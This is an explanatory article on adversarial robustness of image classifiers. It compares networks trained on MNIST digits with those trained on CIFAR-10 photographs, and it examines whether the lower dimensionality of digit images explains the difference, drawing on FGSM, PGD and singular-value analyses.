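# Data dimensionality and adversarial robustness: why networks trained on MNIST digits are harder to fool than networks trained on CIFAR-10 objects

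## What are adversarial examples, and what does it mean for images to be low-dimensional?

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone has deliberately altered its inputs to make it fail. Most research on it concerns image classifiers, neural networks that take a picture and return a label. Much of that research uses two collections of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs of animals and vehicles). The same network is harder to fool when trained on MNIST than when trained on CIFAR-10. Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021), in *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, measured this difference and suggested that it arises partly because digit images occupy fewer dimensions than photographs do.

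### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates this with a picture of a panda. The network labels the original correctly and the altered copy incorrectly, though the two can look identical to a person.

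The term "adversarial examples" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took an image and a wrong label, then searched for the smallest change that would make the network assign that label while keeping every pixel within its valid range. They always found such a change for every network they studied.

Random noise is much less harmful than adversarial changes. One of their small MNIST networks got every training image wrong after adversarial changes of about 0.065 per pixel on average, on a scale where 0 is blank paper and 1 is full ink. Larger random noise, at 0.1 per pixel, caused no errors in that network, and noise of 0.3 caused errors on only about 4% of images. The effect depends mostly on the direction of the change, which an attacker can choose.

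Researchers usually quantify "slightly" with a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), which is the largest change an attacker may make. A budget is meaningful only with a norm, which is a rule for measuring the size of a change. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any one pixel value. The l2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel value.

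Perturbations with the same l-infinity norm can have very different l2 norms when images differ in size. If an attacker shifts each of the 784 values in an MNIST image by 0.1, the change has an l-infinity norm of 0.1 and an l2 norm of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. Shifting each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 0.1 gives the same l-infinity norm but an l2 norm of about 5.5. The size of a perturbation also depends on the pixel scale. Some papers use pixel values from 0 to 255 and others from 0 to 1, so a budget of 8 on the first scale is a budget of 0.031 on the second.

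Budgets also have a natural upper limit. As Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, an attacker who may change each pixel by more than half the full range can turn any picture into a uniform grey square. No classifier could be expected to classify the result correctly.

### Two attacks

The two attacks that matter most here both adapt the method used to train networks. For a network with weights θ, the loss L(θ, x, y) grows as the network's answer for image x gets further from the correct label y. Training calculates how the loss changes with the weights, then adjusts them to reduce it. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and calculates how the loss changes with the pixels, then alters the image to increase the loss.

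Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the simpler of the two, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It takes a single step:

1. Feed the image to the network and compute the loss for the correct label.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. This gives a slope for each pixel value: how fast the loss rises as that value rises.
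3. Throw away the size of each slope and keep its sign.
4. Move every pixel value by the whole of ε in the direction of its sign.

In symbols, the altered image is

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)).

An attacker can discard the sizes of the slopes because, under an l-infinity budget, changing one pixel by ε leaves just as much room to change the others. If the loss is roughly linear near x, the best an attacker can do is change each pixel as far as the budget allows, in whichever direction raises the loss.

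Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear classifier to explain why this does so much damage. Such a classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. With n pixel values and weights of average size m, the sign attack shifts the total by ε × m × n. If, for example, ε = 0.1 and m = 0.05, each pixel shifts the total by an average of only 0.005, but 784 pixels together shift it by 3.92. The effect on the output can therefore grow with the number of pixels even though the l-infinity size of the change stays the same. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough to have the same weakness. With ε = 0.25, the attack made one of their MNIST networks misclassify 89.4% of the altered test images.

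Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the many-step version:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient at the current point and take a sign step of small size α.
3. If any pixel value is now more than ε from its original value, pull it back to the limit. This is the projection.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.

Writing Π for the projection, each round is

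xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y))).

PGD recomputes the slopes at each step, so it can follow a curved loss surface, whereas FGSM uses only the slopes at the starting point. For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 0.3 and 40 steps of 0.01. For CIFAR-10, they used a budget of 8/255 and trained with 7 steps of 2/255. In both cases the steps add up to more than the budget (0.4 and 14/255), so a pixel can move from its original value to the limit with some steps to spare. They also restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of a few images and found that the final losses were all similar. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD.

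### Robust accuracy and adversarial training

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within a given budget. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn et al., 2023), a survey of how data affect robustness, distinguishes it from standard accuracy, the share classified correctly when the images are unaltered.

Robust accuracy depends on which attacks were tried. In 2017 the most robust MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues scored 98.8% on clean images. At a fixed budget of 0.3, the same network scored 95.6% under FGSM, 93.2% under 40 steps of PGD, and 89.3% under 100 steps of PGD with 20 random restarts. A robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on how robust the network really is, and a weak attack can make a network look more robust than it is.

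How a network was trained makes an even bigger difference. Standard training lowers the average loss on ordinary images. Adversarial training lowers the loss on images perturbed by an attack, with the perturbations recomputed at each step to target the network in its current state. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to clean images and FGSM images, which reduced one kind of MNIST network's error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%.

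Mądry and colleagues put the idea in a form that most later work has adopted. They look for weights θ that solve

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where the average runs over images x with their labels y, and δ is any perturbation within the budget. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and PGD gives an approximate answer to it. The outer minimum is ordinary training, carried out on whatever the attacker came up with. If the loss stays small even at the inner maximum, then no perturbation within the budget fools the network.

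"Harder to fool" can mean that networks are more robust after standard training, which isn't designed to make them robust, or that adversarial training can make them more robust. Kunhardt and colleagues tested the first meaning, with FGSM as the only attack.

### The two datasets

MNIST contains 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of the digits 0 to 9. Each image has 28 × 28 greyscale pixels, or 784 values. LeCun, Cortes and Burges started with pure black-and-white images, as they describe in *The MNIST Database*. They resized each digit to fit a box of 20 × 20 pixels, which introduced some grey at the edges of the strokes, and then placed its centre of mass in the middle of the 28 × 28 image. The box covers 400 pixels, so at least 384 of the 784 pixels in any image are background. Nearly all the rest are either ink or blank. Goodfellow and colleagues call the images "essentially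 binary" and note that people have no trouble reading digits with quite large perturbations.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Krizhevsky, who created it with Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton, describes it as a labelled subset of the much larger 80 million tiny images collection. The ten classes are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with separate values for red, green and blue, which makes 3,072 values. The images have no blank border and no standard position for the object, and the background can be anything.

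### Images as points, and the singular values of a dataset

The pixel values of an image with 784 of them can serve as the coordinates of a point in a 784-dimensional space, called pixel space. A dataset is then a cloud of points, and an adversarial perturbation is a short move away from one of them. The l2 norm of the perturbation is the straight-line distance moved.

To describe the shape of the cloud, we first put the images in a table with one row per image and one column per pixel value. The table is 60,000 × 784 for the MNIST training set and 50,000 × 3,072 for the CIFAR-10 training set. We then subtract each column's average from its values, which centres the cloud on the origin and gives the centred data matrix.

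The first principal component is the direction along which the cloud varies most. The second is the direction of greatest variation perpendicular to the first, and so on until no directions remain. Each component has a singular value, σ, which measures how far the cloud extends along it. *Singular Value Decomposition* (Agron, 2026) gives the variance along a component as σ² / (n − 1) for n images. The term "singular value" comes from a theorem that any matrix A factors as A = UΣVᵀ. For a centred data matrix, the columns of V are the principal components and the diagonal of Σ holds the singular values.

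A very small dataset shows how this works. Take four points in the plane: (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Their average is already the origin. The cloud is widest horizontally, so the first principal component is the horizontal direction and the second is the vertical one. To get a singular value, square the coordinates along that component, add them up and take the root:

- Horizontally, 9 + 9 + 0 + 0 = 18, and √18 ≈ 4.24.
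- Vertically, 0 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, and √2 ≈ 1.41.

The variances are 18/3 = 6 and 2/3 ≈ 0.67, which means the first direction carries 18/20, or 90%, of the total.

Now suppose someone stores only the horizontal coordinate of each point. The first two points are unchanged, the other two move to the origin, and 10% of the variance is lost. This is compression by principal components. The Eckart–Young theorem, which Agron explains, guarantees that keeping the k largest singular values gives the closest approximation to the data matrix possible with k directions, measured by Euclidean error. If the last two points had been at the origin already, the second singular value would have been zero and the compression would have lost nothing. The data would have looked two-dimensional because each point had two coordinates, but all the points would have lain on one line.

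A set of images lies in a low-dimensional subspace when only a few of its singular values are nonzero. A pixel that is blank in every image, for instance, adds a coordinate but no variation, so it contributes a singular value of zero. Real images also vary slightly in many directions, and the singular values for those directions are small but not zero. Counting nonzero singular values counts these directions the same as those with large variation, so it can give a much higher dimension than counting only the directions that account for most of the variance.

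### Ambient and intrinsic dimension

An image's ambient dimension is the number of pixel values it contains, which is 784 for MNIST and 3,072 for CIFAR-10. This number depends on how the images are stored as much as on what they show. Doubling the width and height of every digit image would quadruple the ambient dimension without adding any visual detail.

The intrinsic dimension is the number of independent ways in which the images vary locally. It can be even smaller than the singular values suggest, because the data may lie on a curved shape. For example, points spread evenly around a circle have two equal singular values, so neither direction can be dropped, but the angle alone specifies where a point lies on the circle. These points have an ambient dimension of two and an intrinsic dimension of one. Similarly, as a handwritten 7 rotates, its image traces a curve through pixel space that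 may bend through many directions, although only the angle of rotation changes.

In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) estimate intrinsic dimension from the distances between each image and its nearest neighbours. The higher the dimension, the faster the number of neighbours grows with distance. Doubling the search radius roughly doubles the number of neighbours on a line and roughly quadruples it on a flat sheet. By this method, MNIST and CIFAR-10 both have an intrinsic dimension far lower than the number of pixel values in each image.

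### The low-dimension explanation

Kunhardt and colleagues propose, in one sentence of their paper's closing discussion, that MNIST networks are "likely" more robust than CIFAR-10 networks "in part" because the digit images occupy a lower-dimensional subspace. They explain in a parenthesis that by this they mean MNIST has fewer nonzero singular values than CIFAR-10, so a fixed number of principal components compresses it better. Their claim is therefore about flat subspaces and not directly about intrinsic dimension.

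They did not measure either dataset's spectrum, which is the full list of its singular values in descending order. But part of the claim follows from how they prepared the images. To run identical networks on both datasets, they enlarged the digits to 32 × 32 pixels and converted them to three colour channels. If the three channels are copies of the same grey picture, the enlarged digits can have at most 1,024 nonzero singular values out of a possible 3,072. The same limit would apply to any grey pictures prepared this way, including photographs.

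For the structure of the images, they cite only *The local low-dimensionality of natural images* (Hénaff, Ballé and colleagues, 2014). Hénaff and colleagues applied sets of small filters to photographs and found that the filter responses within a neighbourhood often lie close to a low-dimensional subspace. They did not study digits. If anything, their result shows low-dimensional structure in photographs, which the explanation requires to be higher-dimensional than digits, though they measured it within small patches and not across a whole dataset.

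Kunhardt and colleagues also do not explain why a network trained on data confined to a few directions should resist an attacker who moves the image in all the others. An attacker can change any pixel of a digit image, including those that are blank in every training example. Their suggestion is still a natural one, because Xiong and colleagues, who reviewed 77 papers, report that high dimensionality is generally bad for robustness.

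## How much harder are digit networks to fool, and is it the images or the task?

Kunhardt and colleagues devised a measure of robustness on which networks trained on MNIST scored between four and nine times as high as the same networks trained on CIFAR-10. Researchers using stronger attacks have also found a large difference. Its cause is harder to establish because the datasets differ in both their images (ink strokes on a blank background versus colour photographs) and their task (naming a digit versus naming an animal or a vehicle).

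### A score that allows for different starting points

Robust accuracy at a single budget depends heavily on the budget chosen, and it favours networks that were more accurate to begin with. ResNet50, one of the networks in the 2021 study, classified about 99% of unaltered MNIST images and about 80% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. If an attack fooled it on half of those correctly classified images in each dataset, its robust accuracy would be about 49.5% on MNIST and 40% on CIFAR-10, even though the proportional loss was the same.

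Kunhardt and colleagues therefore measure accuracy over a whole interval of budgets and divide out the starting accuracy. Their score, normalised robustness or R, is

R = 1 / [f(ε₀) · (ε₁ − ε₀)] × ∫ f(ε) dε,

where f(ε) is the network's accuracy against an attack with budget ε, and the integral runs from ε₀ to ε₁. In their experiments ε₀ is 0 and ε₁ is 0.3, so f(ε₀) is simply the clean accuracy. The integral is the area under the curve of accuracy against budget. If the attack has no effect at any budget, R is 1. If the network gets nearly everything wrong at nearly every budget, R is close to 0.

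Take an invented network with accuracies of 0.9, 0.45, 0.09 and 0 at budgets of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Joining the four points with straight lines gives three strips of area:

- From 0 to 0.1, the area is 0.1 × (0.9 + 0.45) / 2 = 0.0675.
- From 0.1 to 0.2, it is 0.1 × (0.45 + 0.09) / 2 = 0.027.
- From 0.2 to 0.3, it is 0.1 × (0.09 + 0) / 2 = 0.0045.

The total is 0.099. Dividing by the clean accuracy and the width of the interval gives R = 0.099 / (0.9 × 0.3) = 0.37.

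Multiplying R by 0.3 gives the average smallest budget needed to fool the network on images it initially gets right, counting any budget above 0.3 as 0.3. For the invented network, that average is 0.11. This works because f(ε)/f(0) is the share of those images that the network still gets right at a budget of ε, and the area under that curve equals the average. The result is exact only if an image that fools the network at one budget also does so at every larger budget. FGSM doesn't guarantee that, and in some of the CIFAR-10 curves accuracy rises slightly at large budgets.

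### The same networks on two datasets

The 2021 study used three kinds of network. LeNet, built to read handwritten digits, is a small convolutional network, meaning it slides the same small filters across the whole image. ResNet50 is a much larger convolutional network with 50 layers. The third network has a single hidden layer of 7,500 units, each connected to every pixel value, so its design does not depend on how the pixels are arranged.

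For each kind of network, Kunhardt and colleagues drew 20 sets of random starting weights and trained one network on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10 from each set, so a lucky starting point could not favour either dataset. They used the same training settings for both datasets and no data augmentation (adding shifted or flipped copies of the training images). LeNet and the one-hidden-layer network trained for 300 epochs, or passes through the training set, and ResNet50 trained for 125.

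Matching the weights required images of the same format, so the digits had to be enlarged to 32 × 32 pixels and given three colour channels. In preliminary tests, networks trained on the resized digits were slightly less robust than networks trained on the originals, though their architectures also differed. These tests show no sign that resizing created the digits' advantage.

The attack was FGSM at nine budgets: 0, 0.0125, 0.025, 0.05, and then every 0.05 up to 0.3. The fully trained networks had these average scores, which Kunhardt and colleagues give in their appendix:

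| Network | R on MNIST | R on CIFAR-10 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.521 | 0.097 | 5.4 |
| ResNet50 | 0.572 | 0.139 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer | 0.313 | 0.034 | 9.2 |

For LeNet, this means that FGSM needed to change each pixel by about 0.16 on average to fool the digit network, and by about 0.03 to fool the photograph network. Across the 20 runs, the standard deviation of R for LeNet was about 0.01 on both datasets, far smaller than the difference between the two networks.

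The highest ratio may be an underestimate. The calculation draws a straight line between measured points, so a network whose accuracy reaches zero by the first nonzero budget, 0.0125, gets R = 0.021 even if its accuracy reached zero at a smaller budget. The one-hidden-layer network's score of 0.034 on CIFAR-10 is not far above that minimum.

Training widened the difference. After one epoch, ResNet50 was about equally robust on the two datasets, with R at 0.243 for MNIST and 0.222 for CIFAR-10. The one-hidden-layer network was already more robust on digits, at 0.272 against 0.087. Over the next 299 epochs, its MNIST score rose to 0.313 while its CIFAR-10 score fell to 0.034. So the difference depends partly on what the networks learn from each dataset, not only on the input's format.

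### The same images with two sets of labels

To separate the images from the task, Kunhardt and colleagues made a third dataset by blending the other two. Each "fusion" image F is the average of a digit image M and a photograph C:

F = 0.5M + 0.5C.

The result looks like a faint digit laid over a faint photograph. They made new pairs throughout training, so no digit became associated with any kind of object. They then trained some networks to name the digit and others to name the object, again with 20 networks of each kind per task.

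| Network | R, naming the digit | R, naming the object | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.239 | 0.087 | 2.7 |
| ResNet50 | 0.296 | 0.084 | 3.5 |
| One hidden layer | 0.150 | 0.023 | 6.5 |

The low-dimension explanation can't account for this result. Both tasks use the same kind of blended image, so the input data have the same spectrum whichever label the network has to give. The digit networks were still 2.7 to 6.5 times as robust, so something other than the singular values of the input must be able to produce a large difference in robustness. It could also account for much of the original difference between MNIST and CIFAR-10, though the experiment doesn't show how much.

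The explanation could still hold in an altered form. Because the digits and photographs are paired at random, the blended images vary in every direction in which either varies. A network trained to classify the digit may rely mostly on the directions in which digits vary. Robustness would then depend on the number of dimensions occupied by the part of the image that carries the label. This claim differs from the one about the dataset's singular values, and testing it requires looking at what the networks learn.

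Kunhardt and colleagues concluded from the same experiment that the images matter as well as the task, because digit networks were less robust on blended images than on plain MNIST. The problem with that comparison is that blending halves the digit's contrast while the attacker's budget stays the same.

If a network could read the digit in a blended image and ignore the photograph, changing a blended pixel by ε would have the same effect as changing the original digit's pixel by 2ε, because blending halves the digit's contrast. The average change needed to fool the network would halve, and R would drop to about half its MNIST value, or somewhat more if fooling the network on some plain digits takes a budget above 0.3. Half the MNIST scores are 0.260 for LeNet, 0.286 for ResNet50 and 0.156 for the one-hidden-layer network. The measured scores on blended images are 0.239, 0.296 and 0.150. The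 loss of contrast, rather than the distracting photograph, could therefore explain nearly all of the drop.

The photographs lose half their contrast too, so this problem doesn't undermine the comparison between naming the digit and naming the object. But naming the object is harder, which weakens the comparison in a different way. R divides out the share of clean images that a network gets right, but doesn't account for how narrowly it gets them right. *Image recognition time for humans predicts adversarial vulnerability for models* also used the area under the curve of accuracy against ε, and found that images people recognise quickly withstand attacks better than images that take them several seconds. Digits may simply be easy in this sense, with classes that lie further apart than object classes.

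### Training on one dataset before the other

Kunhardt and colleagues also took networks fully trained on one dataset and retrained them on the other. Very little robustness carried over, which is evidence against the idea that it comes from general ways of processing images that a network learns early.

When networks trained on one dataset and then the other, the second dataset determined nearly all of their robustness. MNIST networks pretrained on CIFAR-10 ended with R at 0.503 for LeNet, 0.569 for ResNet50 and 0.321 for the one-hidden-layer network, all within 0.02 of their scores without pretraining. CIFAR-10 networks pretrained on MNIST ended at 0.109, 0.115 and 0.032, in the same order. Some of the small changes from pretraining are statistically significant, but they go in both directions. Pretraining on MNIST made LeNet slightly more robust on CIFAR-10 and ResNet50 slightly less robust.

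### Do stronger attacks find the same difference?

All of these scores come from FGSM, which takes only one step. Kunhardt and colleagues chose it because it took little compute and already fooled their networks, and they left open whether a stronger attack would make the difference larger. A stronger attack could also have made the difference smaller, because FGSM can fail in a way that would make digit networks in particular look harder to fool than they are. When a network is very confident in a correct answer, its loss is so close to zero that the computer may round the gradient to zero. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM doesn't change the pixels, and the network looks robust.

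Even PGD can fail for this reason, as *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) shows on a CIFAR-10 network with no adversarial training. With perturbations of up to 8/255, PGD left the network with 90.2% accuracy. Dividing the network's outputs by a million restored the gradients without changing any of its answers, and PGD then cut accuracy to 12.9%, or to 2.5% with a larger step size.

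The paper's own attack, FAB, brought the same network down to 0.3% without any rescaling. FAB searches for the smallest change to the image that changes the network's answer. At each step, it approximates the network as linear near the current point, moves to the closest point where that approximation would switch labels, and is pulled back towards the original image. It uses only the gradient's direction, not its size, so very small gradients hinder it less.

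The same paper applies both PGD and FAB, each with 100 random restarts, to a standard network for each dataset. The MNIST network kept 91.9% accuracy at a budget of 0.03, 40.4% at 0.07 and 2.4% at 0.11. The CIFAR-10 network kept only 55.6% at 1/255 (about 0.004) and 5.4% at 3/255 (about 0.012). PGD and FAB gave similar figures throughout, so the digit network's advantage is unlikely to come from a failed attack.

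The smallest l-infinity change that fooled the networks under FAB averaged 0.066 for MNIST and 0.006 for CIFAR-10. Dividing by 0.3 puts these on the same scale as R, at about 0.22 and 0.02. Both are lower than any of the corresponding FGSM scores in the 2021 study, and their ratio of about eleven is higher than any of the 2021 ratios. These figures come from different networks, so they do not directly test the 2021 results, but they suggest that the FGSM scores overstate the robustness of both kinds of network and that the difference between them is not an artifact of FGSM.

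The size of the difference depends heavily on the norm. In the l2 (Euclidean) norm, FAB needed an average change of 1.00 for MNIST and 0.21 for CIFAR-10, a ratio of just under five. In the l1 norm, which sums the sizes of the changes to all pixel values, it needed 6.04 and 2.87, a ratio of about two. Part of the reason is that the same l-infinity budget allows a Euclidean change about twice as large in a CIFAR-10 image as in an MNIST image of the original size. The l2 ratio is more relevant to an explanation based on singular values, because singular values also measure Euclidean distances.

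An MNIST network was also harder to fool with an attack that works by querying the network. The attack in *$L_p$-norm Distortion-Efficient Adversarial Attack* (2024) succeeded less often against an MNIST network than against a CIFAR-10 network when allowed the same number of queries. It also needed a larger median l2 change to fool the MNIST network.

### Clothes in the format of digits, and digits in photographs

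Two other datasets help separate the effect of the task from the effect of the images. Fashion-MNIST contains greyscale pictures of clothes in the same format as MNIST, with the same numbers of training and test images. SVHN (Street View House Numbers) shares MNIST's task of naming digits, but its images are cropped from photographs of house numbers. SVHN networks should resemble MNIST networks in robustness if the task matters more, while Fashion-MNIST networks should resemble them if the image format matters more.

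The most useful comparison comes from *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017), which uses the same small convolutional design on all three datasets. The paper's subject is a form of robust training that makes it possible to prove, for some images, that no perturbation within the budget can change the network's answer. Training minimises an upper bound on the loss that any attacker could cause, where ordinary adversarial training uses the loss that one particular attack achieves. The paper also gives results for standard training, and its error rates convert to these accuracies:

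| Dataset | Budget | Standard training: clean | Standard: FGSM | Standard: PGD | Robust training: clean | Robust: PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 98.9% | 50.0% | 18.3% | 98.2% | 95.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 90.6% | 22.0% | 18.2% | 78.3% | 68.4% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 84.0% | 37.8% | 16.6% | 79.6% | 66.3% |

After standard training, the SVHN network kept about a fifth of its clean accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.01, as the MNIST network did at 0.1. Recognising digits evidently gives a network little protection when the digits are in photographs. The SVHN result was similar to that of the standard CIFAR-10 network attacked with FAB, which had 11.8% accuracy left at a budget of 2.5/255 (about 0.01).

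The Fashion-MNIST results are harder to interpret because they depend on the attack. Under FGSM, the clothes network was much easier to fool than the digit network, keeping 22% accuracy compared with 50%, but under PGD the two were level. FGSM alone would have suggested that digits have a large advantage over clothes in the same format, which is a reason for caution about the exact ratios in the 2021 study. However, the single PGD budget of 0.1 left both networks with so little accuracy that it may hide a difference at smaller budgets.

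Other FGSM tests fit this pattern. In *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks using Convolutional Auto-Encoders* (2023), an undefended MNIST network kept 91% accuracy at a budget of 0.1, and a Fashion-MNIST network kept 48%. The budgets in that paper go up to 1.5, which is more than the full range of a pixel on a 0-to-1 scale, so its figures are comparable with each other but perhaps not with those in other papers. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) found that FGSM reduced accuracy less on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST than on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

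The gap between digits and clothes is much clearer with robust training. At the same budget of 0.1, the robustly trained MNIST network kept 95.9% accuracy under PGD and lost under one point of clean accuracy compared with standard training. The Fashion-MNIST network kept 68.4% and lost more than 12 points of clean accuracy. Fashion-MNIST is therefore much harder to defend than MNIST, even though its images have the same format.

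More recent evidence on SVHN is weak. In *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models*, John and Behmanush (2026) fine-tuned three networks pretrained on ImageNet on each dataset, then attacked them with PGD at budgets from 0.001 to 0.5. For two of the three, the lowest accuracy was slightly higher on SVHN than on MNIST. But a MobileNet network's accuracy on MNIST never fell below 69.6%, even at 0.5, a budget large enough to turn every digit into a grey square. The attack must therefore have missed changes that would have fooled the network.

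Changing the task from objects to digits made networks much more robust on the blended images, but the digit task did not help on SVHN. The two results are compatible if what matters is the visual form of whatever the network has to recognise. The digit in a blended image is still an MNIST digit, a clean stroke of nearly uniform brightness in a standard position, whereas SVHN digits vary in colour, typeface and lighting. Changing the task in the 2021 experiment meant changing which half of the picture the network had to classify, and the two halves differ in much more than the names of their classes.

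### Budgets and records for adversarially trained networks

Researchers who train networks to resist attacks account for the difference by allowing attackers a larger budget on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. Mądry and colleagues chose 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 (about 0.031) for CIFAR-10, and these values have hardly changed since. *An Orthogonal Classifier for Improving the Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) uses the same two, and also uses 0.3 for Fashion-MNIST. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) tests MNIST at 0.1 and 0.3 and CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 8/255. Robust accuracy on MNIST is therefore usually measured against an attacker with almost ten times the budget used for CIFAR-10.

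Digit networks still do well under that much larger budget. Under the attacks in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues kept 87.2% accuracy at 0.3, the budget it had trained with. Its accuracy fell sharply beyond that, to 64.2% at 0.325 and 11.7% at 0.35.

This robustness also barely extends to changes measured in l2. The average l2 change needed to fool the network was 1.12, compared with 1.00 for a standard MNIST network. For CIFAR-10, adversarial training against l-infinity attacks raised the average from 0.21 to 0.73, so the digit network's advantage in l2 shrank from nearly five times to about one and a half times. One likely reason is that MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, which allows a special defence against l-infinity attacks. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017)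 reports that rounding every pixel to 0 or 1 gives a standard network robustness similar to that of the adversarially trained one.

RobustBench publicly ranks defended CIFAR-10 networks by their accuracy against AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks, at a budget of 8/255. A standard network in the ranking gets 94.78% of clean images right and none of the attacked ones. The network that Mądry and colleagues published in 2018 gets 44.04% of attacked images right. The highest figure in April 2026 was 73.71%, for a 2024 network trained on 300 million additional synthetic images.

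*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a survey of 98 of the ranking's CIFAR-10 networks, gives a slightly higher figure of 75.28% for MeanSparse, which it names as the most robust. That is the network's score under AutoAttack, but RobustBench also lists a more effective attack that reduces it to 73.10%.

Making a network robust lowers its clean accuracy more on photographs than on digits. Bunzel found that the defended CIFAR-10 networks had clean accuracy 7.6 percentage points lower, on average, than standard networks of the same or a similar design. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues still classified 98.8% of clean images correctly.

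RobustBench has no MNIST ranking, so there is no equivalent record for digits in 2025 or 2026. The progress on CIFAR-10 has not solved the problem there. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) describes 8/255 as the most common perturbation limit for CIFAR images and notes that networks are still nowhere near as robust as human vision.

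The difference is clearest when the perturbation budgets are nearly equal. At 0.031, the best CIFAR-10 network in the ranking, adversarially trained on hundreds of millions of images, gets 73.7% right. At 0.03, an MNIST network with no defence gets about 92% right.

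## How many dimensions do digits and photographs occupy?

Digits occupy fewer dimensions than photographs by some measures and more by others. MNIST has fewer nonzero singular values than CIFAR-10 and about half its intrinsic dimension. But a few directions account for most of the variation among photographs, while the variation among digits is spread over several dozen. Photographs therefore have fewer dimensions than digits by measures that give more weight to high-variance directions.

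### Nonzero singular values

The rank of a dataset is its number of nonzero singular values. Kunhardt and colleagues meant rank when they wrote that digits occupy a lower-dimensional subspace, and MNIST does have a lower rank than CIFAR-10.

*Mini-batch learning of exponential family finite mixture models* (2019) reports that 65 of the 784 pixels are blank in all 70,000 MNIST images. Each blank pixel contributes a singular value of zero, so the rank of the data matrix is at most 719. So few pixels are always blank because LeCun and colleagues centred each digit by its centre of mass, so a lopsided digit extends further on one side. Across the whole dataset, some ink reaches nearly every part of the border.

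The rank can be even lower for just a few of the digits. *Modularity Component Analysis versus Principal Component Analysis* (2015) found 644 nonzero values in a subset of 1s, 5s and 7s, and 623 in a subset of 1s, 7s and 9s. Low rank also limits which methods can be used on the data. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (2025) points out that the near-constant pixels at the edges prevent the direct use of some classical methods, which have to invert the covariance matrix. The matrix has no inverse if the data have no variance in some direction.

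Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, found that the last 1,024 of CIFAR-10's 3,072 principal components hold 0.02% of the variance. Because that share isn't zero and the components come in descending order, at least the first of those 1,024 must have a nonzero singular value, so the data has rank 2,049 or more. The rank is probably the full 3,072, because camera noise and other small irregularities add a little variation in every direction.

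So the claim is literally true, but rank is a fragile measure. One stray grey pixel in one of the 60,000 images would make one of MNIST's zero singular values nonzero. Adding noise too faint to see would raise MNIST's rank to 784 without changing anything that matters about the digits.

Rank also depends on the storage format, since grey versions of the CIFAR-10 photographs could have at most 1,024 nonzero singular values. Enlarging the digits in the 2021 experiment added 2,288 coordinates but no new kinds of variation. Each new pixel is normally a weighted average of old ones, so the digits' rank stays at 719 or below, apart from rounding effects.

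### How many components hold most of the variance?

A less fragile approach is to ask how many principal components it takes to reach a given share of the total variance. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, did this for both datasets. They squared the singular values and added them up from the largest down:

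| Share of variance | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 86 components (11.0% of 784) | 98 components (3.2% of 3,072) |
| 95% | 153 components (19.5% of 784) | 216 components (7.0% of 3,072) |

Digits need fewer components than photographs, though only slightly fewer at 90%. Photographs, however, occupy a much smaller share of their ambient dimension.

The reversal comes from the file format. In the 2021 experiment, images from both datasets had 3,072 values. Copying a grey picture into three channels triples the variance of each component but doesn't change its share of the total. The digits would therefore still need about 86 components to reach 90% of the variance, though enlarging the images could change this number slightly. Those 86 components are 2.8% of 3,072, compared with 3.2% for the photographs. So small a difference is unlikely to make one kind of network four to nine times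 as robust as the other.

Kunhardt and colleagues also wrote that a fixed number of principal components compresses MNIST better than CIFAR-10, but this depends on the number. It holds with 153 components, which keep 95% of the variance in MNIST, because CIFAR-10 needs 216 to keep 95%.

The first 16 principal components, however, hold more of the variance of CIFAR-10 than of MNIST. Prach and Lampert found that they hold 72% for CIFAR-10. For MNIST, the first ten hold roughly 49%, and the tenth holds only 2.4%. Each later component holds no more than the tenth, so the first 16 hold at most about 63%.

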